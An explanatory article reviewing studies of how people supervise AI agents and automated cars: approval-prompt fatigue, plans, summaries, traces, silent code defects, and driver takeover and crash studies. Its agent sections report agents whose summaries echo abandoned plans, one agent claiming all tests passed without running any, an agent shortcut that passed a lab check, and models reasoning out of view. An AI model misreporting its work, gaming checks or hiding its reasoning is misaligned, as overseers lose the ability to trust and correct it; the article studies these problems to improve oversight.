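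Unfaithful reasoning is a more serious problem for anyone who reads a model's reasoning to catch bad motives or forbidden shortcuts. Future models may also show less reasoning to read. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An official who suspects that the postcode influenced a recommendation would learn more by changing the postcode, rerunning the claim several times and comparing the results than by asking the model for its reasons.

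## Studies of people supervising AI agents

A person supervising an AI agent has to judge a long series of actions, most of them harmless, whereas a person reviewing AI advice judges one answer at a time. The agent may also keep working while its supervisor does something else. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an online shop. The agent proposes a plan, such as reading the payment code, changing one function and running the tests, and the developer can accept it, edit it or send it back. While working, the agent may stop at an approval prompt, where the developer allows or refuses one action, such as deleting a folder. The developer can also watch the trace, a running record of the agent's steps, tool uses and stated reasons. At the end, the agent writes a summary of what it did.

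*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists other common controls, including buttons for pausing the agent or taking over from it, and a preference for actions that people can undo. To find out what people do with such controls, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers set limits and standing instructions in advance, planned with the agent, and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked. Twelve of them worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so the group's habits may not be typical.

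### Approval prompts

Unlike an ordinary display, an approval prompt makes the agent wait until the person responds. People can still respond without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans.

Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them. The higher rejection rate for plans may reflect preference rather than care, since people can reject a plan because they would do the job differently, but they have little to object to in a command that lists the files in a folder.

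Other figures are stronger evidence that people find permission prompts a nuisance. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. An automatic checker, which reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

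The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

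Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may already have had a habit of clicking approve without reading. Others may have read the command and seen nothing wrong with it. A record of approvals doesn't show whether a tester read the command.

The study does not show how well developers would supervise an agent in their own projects. There, they have more to lose than a tester in an environment built for a study, and they know which folders matter. But nobody is evaluating them, and they may be hurrying to finish something else.

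The trial didn't vary explanations either. Every tester had the dangerous command on the screen, so the prompt was transparent in the narrow sense that it displayed what the agent was about to do, but this was rarely enough to make testers refuse. The trial can't show whether more people would have refused if the prompt had added a plain sentence such as "This will erase the customer database".

Requiring approval from both the testers and the checker would have raised the share of commands blocked only slightly, from 89.0 per cent with the checker alone to 89.6 per cent. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the checker allowed, while the checker blocked 800 that the testers approved. If the testers and the checker had missed commands independently of each other, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116. The shortfall suggests that some dangerous commands were hard for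 both to recognise.

Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the checker. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose which mode to work in and may have used the two modes for different jobs. The company published all these results to support making the checker the default. It does not report how often the testers or the checker blocked harmless commands in the trial.

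### Plans and summaries

People usually review a plan before the agent acts, and they review far fewer plans than prompts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer, using 48 participants and live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan. But once such an action was visible, plan-based supervision did not improve people's success in stopping it to the same degree.

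Plans therefore seem to help mainly by preventing problems. Chen and colleagues also conclude from participants' comments that whether people stepped in depended on which controls they had and whether a risky moment seemed to need a human decision. Agreeing on a plan to buy a train ticket may stop the agent from using the wrong website, but it won't alert the person when the agent ticks a box for travel insurance.

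Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues put a lot of work into plans. They broke large jobs into small pieces, argued with the agent about its design, and sometimes wrote the hardest piece of code themselves. But when they reviewed the result, many treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done.

Agents' records suggest that relying on an agent's stated plan is unsafe. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents in their own projects. When an agent had stated a plan, it abandoned an average of 28 per cent of the steps. Developers were no more likely to change or remove the agent's code afterwards if it had departed from its plan, so departing from the plan was not a sign of bad work. An agent should change its plan if it finds the bug somewhere unexpected, for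 example, but a developer who has read only the plan doesn't know what the agent did.

The final summary covers little of what the agent did. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical summary made four claims. On average, the summary referred to about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave the summaries alone to a language model and asked it to work out what kinds of action the agent had taken. The model recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

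When agents followed their plans, the sequence of actions in their summaries tended to match the log. The further they departed from their plans, the more the summaries resembled the plans instead. A developer who compares a plan with its summary may therefore find that they agree, although neither matches the work. This is more worrying than the summaries' omissions, because any useful summary leaves out most of the work. The study compared only broad types of action, such as reading a file or running a command, so it doesn't establish that the summaries were false about results.

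Some individual claims lacked support. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. Linking each claim to the action that verified it would expose this immediately, because there would be no test run to link to.

### Traces

Traces contain much of what summaries leave out, but few people read them closely. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did not deliberately look at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the rest glanced at it. They relied on rougher signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that it seemed unnecessary to watch closely because the developers gave agents small jobs that finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and this explanation fits less well now that people leave agents running for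 hours.

In a later survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1 per cent said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Only 30.8 per cent said they review changes step by step. These figures are self-reported, so respondents may have overstated how carefully they review.

The amount of text to read is a large part of the problem. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that was asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take longer to read than it would take to look up the birthplaces.

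Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to design a better trace. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. In the first, participants supervised the agent on three jobs at once. One job was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only half of the participants affected noticed. Another participant asked for a pizza and believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, when it had added only two.

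The next study compared three ways of condensing a finished trace. Participants who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps did worst, identifying 39 per cent of the wrong answers. Those who saw a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, together with the assumptions the agent had made, did best, at 65 per cent. Each design was tested with different questions, so the gap may partly reflect their difficulty. The participants' reasons also help to explain it. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still copy the wrong number in one of them.

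For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the trace and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original trace and four with the redesigned one, and half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

| | Original trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements (of 48) | 35 | 37 |
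| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the redesigned trace, accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent, but only because people rejected two fewer right answers. They caught wrong answers about 40 seconds faster but did not catch more of them. When they missed a wrong answer, they were more confident in their judgement than with the original trace.

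With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only just statistically significant. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new design. The checklist may explain the rise in confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met. An automatic checklist based on the same account would repeat these mistakes.

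### Defects that nothing signals

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people check an agent's work. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment about the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect and still passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

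Participants readily identified the visible defects but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79 per cent of the silent defects they missed. One participant explained that when the checks and test cases passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Participants knew about the checks' limits at the start but evidently didn't keep them in mind.

Hardly anyone had failed to check at all. Dissanayake and colleagues followed each of the 71 cases to the point where checking broke down.

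| What the participant did | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two further defects by other routes. The largest loss came when they chose what to check. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero. A note that no test had covered refunds might have prompted someone to try that, whereas a longer explanation of the code might not have. Dissanayake and colleagues proposed such notes but did not test them.

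Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze, and the results suggest that eye movements are an unreliable sign of poor supervision. Across all silent defects, people's eyes moved less often when they fixed the defect than when they missed it. But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, the difference in how often their eyes jumped disappeared, and the difference in how many times their gaze settled on something reversed. Time was a better guide, as people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

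A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the finding is worth following up, but the rate is not reliable. The pattern fits the laboratory finding that people form fixed expectations of a machine when it performs consistently.

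In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways in which agents fail the people who delegate work to them. The failures that participants rated as most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice. People who had experienced a given failure rated it as easier to notice than those who had not. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of what participants caught.

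An agent can reach a correct result by a faulty method. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

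Here, as advocates of such records hope, the record of the agent's steps let reviewers catch problems they would have missed by checking only the result. But these reviewers were experts, had time, and were studying the agent's performance rather than trying to finish other work. People under pressure tend to check only the result. One developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* described almost abandoning review when a deadline was near.

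Passi and Singh argue for "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", meaning a few cues that help a person recognise a failure in time to act. Their example is a plot of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A biologist can check this in seconds against what they know about flies, without reading the agent's reasoning. Some errors don't show in the plot, however. If the agent confuses two ways of numbering video frames, every label shifts by one frame and the plot still looks plausible. The argument for such cues is based on observations in one laboratory, where nobody measured how many more errors people caught with them.

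### Whether supervising wears people down

Most of these studies cover an hour or two of supervision. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the broader claim that over months and years, "oversight degrades the overseer." It is a position paper and reports no experiment. Passi also co-wrote the studies based on developer interviews and laboratory fieldwork, so the three works are not fully independent.

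The argument begins with Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use. Developers who leave the coding to an agent lose the practice they need to judge its code. They also face more material than they can read and a stream of prompts they nearly always approve, so they learn to approve quickly. Mitchell and colleagues add a step missing from Bainbridge's account of process plants. If model developers treat approvals as a sign of good work when they train the next model, they may reward agents for confident summaries and simple plans that tired people accept. People would then approve the agent's output more easily, even though it would be harder to judge.

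The evidence for these steps is uneven. Detection was lower after many prompts in the Anthropic trial, but a decline within a session may disappear after a rest, as it did for Mackworth's participants. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for lasting loss of skill largely on studies of people using AI for other work, including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those studies don't measure whether a year of supervising agents makes someone worse at it. The paper describes the training loop as a possibility and gives no example of it happening.

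In the programming experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. So if supervising agents erodes programming skill, it should also make people worse at supervising. But participants improved during the session, fixing 28 per cent of silent defects in the first half and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions did. Practice may explain some of this improvement. Even so, the improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that supervising always makes people worse, and it suggests that supervisors can get better when they learn what they missed.

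Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while a person supervising an agent has to authorise actions as the plan is still unfolding. Another objection, the one most relevant to transparency, is that supervisors only lack good tools, and that better explanations, reasoning traces and logs will meet their needs.

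Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They also want better tools, such as interfaces that group related actions for review. But they argue that explanations depend on capacities that heavy use of agents weakens, that people rarely study explanations in detail, and that a wrong one can anchor a person's judgement. They add that no interface can fully make up for overlong sessions or a supervisor who doesn't understand the work. For those problems they recommend breaks, rotation, training and regular practice without AI.

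The reply is most convincing about the supervisor's working conditions. A developer who has approved prompts all afternoon needs a rest or fewer prompts, and one who can't read the programming language needs a colleague who can. The reply is less convincing about tools in general, because the tools tested so far have mostly given people more or better-organised accounts from the agent itself. The redesigned trace in the Magentic-UI study did this, and it didn't help people catch more errors. Programmers did respond to failed checks, which gave them information missing from the agent's account. An advocate of better tools could fairly say that researchers have hardly begun to test displays that point out what nobody has verified.

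## Simulator, test-track and road studies of drivers

A driver whose car has misread the road has a few seconds to act, whereas a programmer who doubts an agent's code can run another test. Researchers have mostly used simulators to study explanations given to drivers, because collisions there are harmless and every driver meets the same obstacle. On test tracks, they can use real cars and soft obstacles. On public roads, they can film drivers for weeks but can't make the car fail on purpose.

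### Spoken explanations

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students steer a simulated car that braked by itself for hazards such as jaywalkers. As the car braked, a voice told one group what it was doing ("Car is braking"), another why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third both. A fourth group heard nothing. Over 12 kilometres, students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both. Hearing only the reason made no difference.

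Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made students feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about the steering. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Of six driving measures, including collisions, only running over the road edge showed a significant effect. The reported test statistic for that effect gives a p-value of about 0.011, which is above the 0.0083 threshold set by a standard correction for six measures. Students drove most safely with the combined message but felt worst about it, and they felt best about hearing only the reason.

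*Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) studied the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulator. People trusted and liked the car more when it explained an action beforehand, but they were no less anxious. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, told Laurel Thomas of the University of Michigan that advance explanations will depend on cars having better information about roads and traffic.

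Neither experiment tested whether an explanation helps a driver catch a failure. The car in Koo's experiment braked when it should have, and Du's participants answered questionnaires about trust, anxiety, workload and preference.

### Displays that tell drivers when to look

A display of the car's uncertainty has a better chance of changing what drivers attend to, because it can show them when their attention matters most. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed drivers a symbol of an unsure face whenever the automation was uncertain about the situation. When the automation failed, those drivers had more time left before a potential collision. They also understood the situation better and trusted the car more. Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars to show how well the automation was performing. Drivers who saw the bars looked away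 from the road for longer than those who didn't, but took over faster. They also trusted the car less, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on whether the display raises or lowers trust.

*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) provides the most detailed evidence. Thirty-four people solved visual puzzles on a tablet for 20 minutes while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles an hour, through intermittent fog. For half of them, the instrument panel showed a beating heart whose rate rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, and the screen flashed red at each increase. At the end, in thick fog, the car came up behind a stopped vehicle and gave every participant seven seconds to take over.

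When the fog thickened before the takeover, people with the heartbeat display moved about 22 per cent of their viewing time from the puzzles to the driving scene. People without it could see the same fog through the windscreen, but their gaze hardly changed, perhaps because they didn't connect the fog with trouble for the car's sensors. During the takeover, the minimum time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds for people with the display and 1.64 seconds for the others. People with the display also swerved less sharply. Their first reaction was not significantly faster, so they probably benefited from already knowing what was around them.

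This is the best case for transparency as a way of directing attention, but even here the display had drawbacks. People with it solved fewer puzzles even in clear air, reported more effort, and spent about 12 per cent of their time before the takeover looking at the heartbeat. Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would keep up that effort for longer, particularly if the car kept driving safely.

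The experiment also tested the display under ideal conditions. The displayed heart rate followed the fog exactly and was highest before the only failure. In clear weather, it would have shown a low 50 beats a minute even if the car had failed to detect a white truck. All participants also heard an alarm before they had to take over.

A much larger experiment found no such shift in attention. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024), 215 people sat through a filmed 14-minute drive while short documentaries played on the windscreen. One group also saw bars beside the documentaries that grew and turned from green to red as the car's supposed uncertainty rose. In a second group, the words "check environment" replaced the documentaries when uncertainty was high. A third group had both displays, and a fourth had only the documentaries.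 Eye trackers recorded how long people looked at the area where the documentaries played.

| What people had | Seconds on the video area, whole drive | Seconds when uncertainty was low or medium |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 | 430 |
| Uncertainty bars | 512 | 465 |
| Interruptions | 376 | 352 |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 | 332 |

With the bars alone, people spent slightly more time looking at the video, though the increase could be due to chance. Interruptions reduced viewing time, even in the calmer periods when the video was playing for everyone. People who had been interrupted kept glancing at the road afterwards, in a rhythm that Gerber and colleagues call monitoring echoes. They rated the system as no less usable and remembered about as much of the documentaries.

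Several differences might explain why the heartbeat drew people's eyes to the road and the bars didn't. The heartbeat flashed, while the bars changed next to a film that people wanted to watch. A puzzle is also easier to leave than a story. The results with interruptions fit the account of complacency as competition between tasks, since removing the picture temporarily removed the competing task.

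However, people who looked more did not clearly notice more. Participants had to press a button whenever they saw a green sign added to the roadside, and the four groups did about equally well. This is a weak test, because Gerber and colleagues included the signs mainly to give people a reason to watch the road, but it is the experiment's closest measure of whether people took in what they looked at.

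All the drivers in Kunze's and Gerber's experiments used simulated Level 3 automation, so they were free to do other things. A calm display could do harm in a Level 2 car if the driver took it as permission to look away, as drivers may have done with Helldin's bars.

### Failures with no warning

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to that of a Level 2 driver. Their simulated car failed without sounding an alarm or asking the driver to take over. Each of the 48 drivers experienced six such failures, with hazards that included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car and a vehicle pulling into their lane. Some drivers saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around everything the car had detected. Others saw the car's planned path as a green line, and a third group saw both. When the car failed, the hazard had no box around it, or the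 green line ran straight through it.

This design is nearly the same as the one that worked well in the maze experiments, where a highlighted path crossed a wall whenever the advice was wrong. In the car, it did not significantly change how often drivers took over in time. They did so in 186 of the 218 events analysed. Darkness and hidden hazards mattered much more. Drivers took over about a second earlier when the hazard was visible from the start than when something hid it.

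The displays did change how drivers felt. Drivers with the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, on a scale up to 7. Adding the green line to the boxes removed most of that gain. The line raised trust by about 16 points alone and 21 points with the boxes, on a scale where ratings ran from 0 to 91. These drivers trusted the car more even though it had failed to deal with six hazards in one drive.

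Wang and colleagues argue that the displays help indirectly, by improving awareness, because drivers who reported more awareness took over more successfully. But drivers filled in the questionnaire after each event, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well remember having been more aware than someone who has just hit one. The lack of a direct effect is also weak evidence that the displays don't help directly, because the study had only 12 drivers per display and, by the researchers' own calculation, a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also cite an earlier experiment in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved takeovers in silent failures.

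A missing box around a pedestrian is harder to notice than a line crossing a wall in a maze, because the line is visible and the viewer knows where to look. To notice the missing box, a driver must first spot the pedestrian, and a driver who has done that may not need the display.

That last point assumes that a driver who sees a hazard will act on it. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* gives some reason to doubt this. The simulator study compared people who drove themselves with people who supervised the car. Supervising made little consistent difference to how soon people first looked at a hazard, but those who supervised made their first manoeuvre significantly later and were closer to a collision by then.

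### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track near Gothenburg. In two of them, 76 people supervised a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, though a safety driver in the back seat controlled it. For half an hour it followed another car without a fault, at up to 70 kilometres an hour. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane to reveal a garbage bag or a stationary balloon car. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the object.

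Before the drive, the researchers told all 76 participants to supervise continuously and to intervene when needed, and gave objects in the lane as an example of what the car might not handle. Sixty of them received this as classroom training. During the drive, reminders appeared whenever someone looked away too often or for too long. The reminders kept people's eyes on the road but did not prevent the crashes.

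Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the videos of the drivers' responses in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The object first came into view about 11 seconds before the Volvo reached it, disappeared behind the leading car, and reappeared with about three seconds left. All but one of the 76 drivers had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, about a third never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

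Having to hold the wheel made little difference:

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Required to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Not required to | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Met a stationary car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Met a garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |

The groups were so small that the hands-on rule could plausibly cut the crash rate by 17 percentage points or raise it by 25. Nine people under the rule crashed, so a hand on the wheel does not guarantee a response.

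Pipkorn and colleagues report that all 21 crashes were among the 46 drivers who afterwards rated their trust in the car to handle the situation as high. None of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed. Drivers in both groups first showed surprise at about the same time, between seven and eight seconds before reaching the object, but those with high trust typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust. At 70 kilometres an hour, the difference is about 16 metres.

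In the five-step chain, most of these drivers looked and noticed, but they failed to recognise that the car was not going to act, or recognised it too late. Of those who crashed, 95 per cent said they had expected the car to respond. Pipkorn and colleagues think that people driving manually brake when an object grows in their view faster than they expect. Someone who expects the car to brake will tolerate more of that growth before stepping in, and by then it may be too late.

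These answers are weaker evidence because drivers gave them after the event. A person who has just run into a balloon car has a motive to say that the car should have stopped, and may rate their earlier trust higher than it was. The late steering is stronger evidence because it was recorded on video.

Watching the road also mattered more than the last two seconds suggest. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a further analysis in which 70 per cent of the people who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the half-hour before. They may have missed the small signs that helped others work out how the car behaved, or they may have looked away because they already trusted it.

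The results are mostly discouraging for attempts to make a system transparent by explaining its limits in advance. The drivers had been told that the car might not handle objects in the lane, but more than a quarter still waited for it to do so. Half an hour of faultless driving by the car seems to have influenced them more than the briefing. The experiment did not test a live display. A screen showing the lane as empty might have corrected the drivers' expectation if they had seen it before the last three seconds, when they had good reason to look at the road instead.

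The higher trust that Du's and Wang's drivers reported looks less like a success if high trust delays intervention. A display that raises trust would then have to improve recognition enough to make up for the delay.

### How drivers change as they get used to the system

Half an hour is long for an experiment, but car owners use driver assistance for much longer. AAA (2019) examined recordings of everyday driving to see whether people did more secondary tasks, looked away from the road more, or had more safety-critical events when driver assistance was on. Drivers who were used to the technology were more likely to be distracted with it on than with it off, while drivers new to it were less likely to be. The two groups were made up of different people, so something other than experience could explain the contrast.

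Reagan and colleagues (2021), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), followed drivers for a month. At first, those who had a Volvo with partial automation showed little more disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, when they used the automation than when they drove without it. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to show such signs as at the start. Only ten people had that car, but the study compared each of them with their own earlier behaviour, so lasting differences between drivers can't explain the change.

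Morando and colleagues (2021), also at MIT, examined where Tesla drivers looked before and after 290 occasions when they switched off Autopilot in ordinary motorway driving. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. Many were unrelated to driving and went downwards or to the centre of the dashboard, and 22 per cent of those lasted more than two seconds, long enough for a car at 110 kilometres an hour to travel 61 metres.

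In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues also observed drivers on the road and saw signs of complacency and over-trust. In their view, the largest problem with how automation divides the work is that people must keep monitoring while the car steers and controls its speed.

These road studies provide weaker evidence about cause than an experiment would, because drivers choose when to switch the system on. They tend to choose easy stretches of motorway, where they might look away more even without the system. A change in the same driver's behaviour over a month is better evidence, although drivers may also relax as they forget about the camera.

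The road results expose a weakness in the simulator studies, which nearly always test newcomers. If newcomers are unusually careful, as in AAA's recordings, a display that works for them in the first 20 minutes may do little for an owner in the second month. In most simulators the researcher also chooses the distraction, whereas on the road drivers choose something they would rather be doing. The heartbeat display pulled people away from a set of puzzles, but nobody has shown that it would pull them away from a friend's message on a road they drive every day, in a car that has never failed.

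The road studies also do not compare more and less transparent cars. Tesla drivers still took long glances elsewhere even though a screen showed them the lane and nearby vehicles. There was no comparison group without this display, so it may have helped.

### What insurance claims can show

Partial automation might cause crashes by making drivers less attentive, but if the software is good enough, it might prevent more crashes than the inattention causes. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published analyses of insurance claims and police-reported crashes for Nissan and BMW models. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond what automatic emergency braking and similar features already prevented.

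Insurance claims cover real crashes in very large numbers of cars. But an insurer usually knows only that a car had the feature, not whether it was on. Suppose that drivers use it for a quarter of their miles, mostly on motorways, and that those miles produce a tenth of all claims because motorways are relatively safe. If the feature halved crashes while it was on, total claims would fall by only 5 per cent, and if it increased crashes by half, total claims would rise by the same amount. Other differences between people who pay for the feature and people who don't, such as their age, where they live and how far they drive, could hide either effect.

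The claims data therefore don't contradict the studies of glances and phone use. They make it unlikely that partial automation has had a large overall effect on crashes in either direction, but it could still prevent some crashes and cause others. Separating these effects would require records of whether the system was on and what the driver was doing, both for each crash and for comparable miles driven without a crash.

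## Crash investigations

After a serious crash, investigators can often find out whether the automation was on, when the driver braked or steered and, in some cars, where the driver was looking. They have no such records for the miles on which nothing went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that determines the probable causes of accidents but does not assign blame, conducts the most detailed US investigations. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes of Ford cars. One of the cars logged its driver's gaze five times a second in the last five seconds before the crash, but the module that should have stored the car's camera images and detections recorded nothing. Ford learned of the crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum.

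Investigators couldn't work out how often supervision succeeds even from perfect crash records, because those records leave out the failures that drivers catch. Suppose drivers miss 50 failures in a year and each one causes a crash. Investigators would have 50 crashes to study whether drivers had faced 10,000 failures and caught 99.5 per cent of them, or faced 100 and caught half.

The number of crashes a carmaker reports depends on how it learns of them, so counts from different companies are not directly comparable. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving Level 2 systems to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data its cars transmitted, but Ford's data programs did not even transmit whether an airbag had deployed.

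Investigators also know how each drive ended, which can make a hazard seem easier to spot than it was. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people watched very short clips of driving. When only 1 per cent of the clips contained a hazard, people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 per cent of the time. So a finding that an attentive driver would have reacted needs some independent support. In each Ford crash, that support comes from a driver ahead who swerved around the same stationary vehicle, although one of those drivers then lost control.

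### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes while an operator supervised from the driver's seat. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), except the time when the software recognised the emergency, which comes from Smart Cities Dive.

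| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg while travelling at about 45 miles an hour | Spends an extended period looking towards her phone as the car approaches |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Tracks her but never correctly classifies her or predicts her path | |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent | |
| About 1 | | Looks up at the road |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer left |
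| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour | |

The software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. It switched between labelling Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It treated her as moving along the neighbouring lane when it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle, and as standing still when it labelled her an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it started tracking her as a new object and lost the earlier positions from which it could have calculated that she was crossing the car's path.

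A screen showing these labels would have given an attentive operator a good clue that the software had not identified what was ahead, because the labels kept changing. An attentive operator could also have seen the woman with a bicycle directly, since the road was lit. This operator was looking at her phone and would probably have missed both the labels and the woman.

The NTSB ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash, so knowing more probably would not have kept her eyes on the road, though an explanation before the drive might have given her a reason to watch the stretches between crosswalks.

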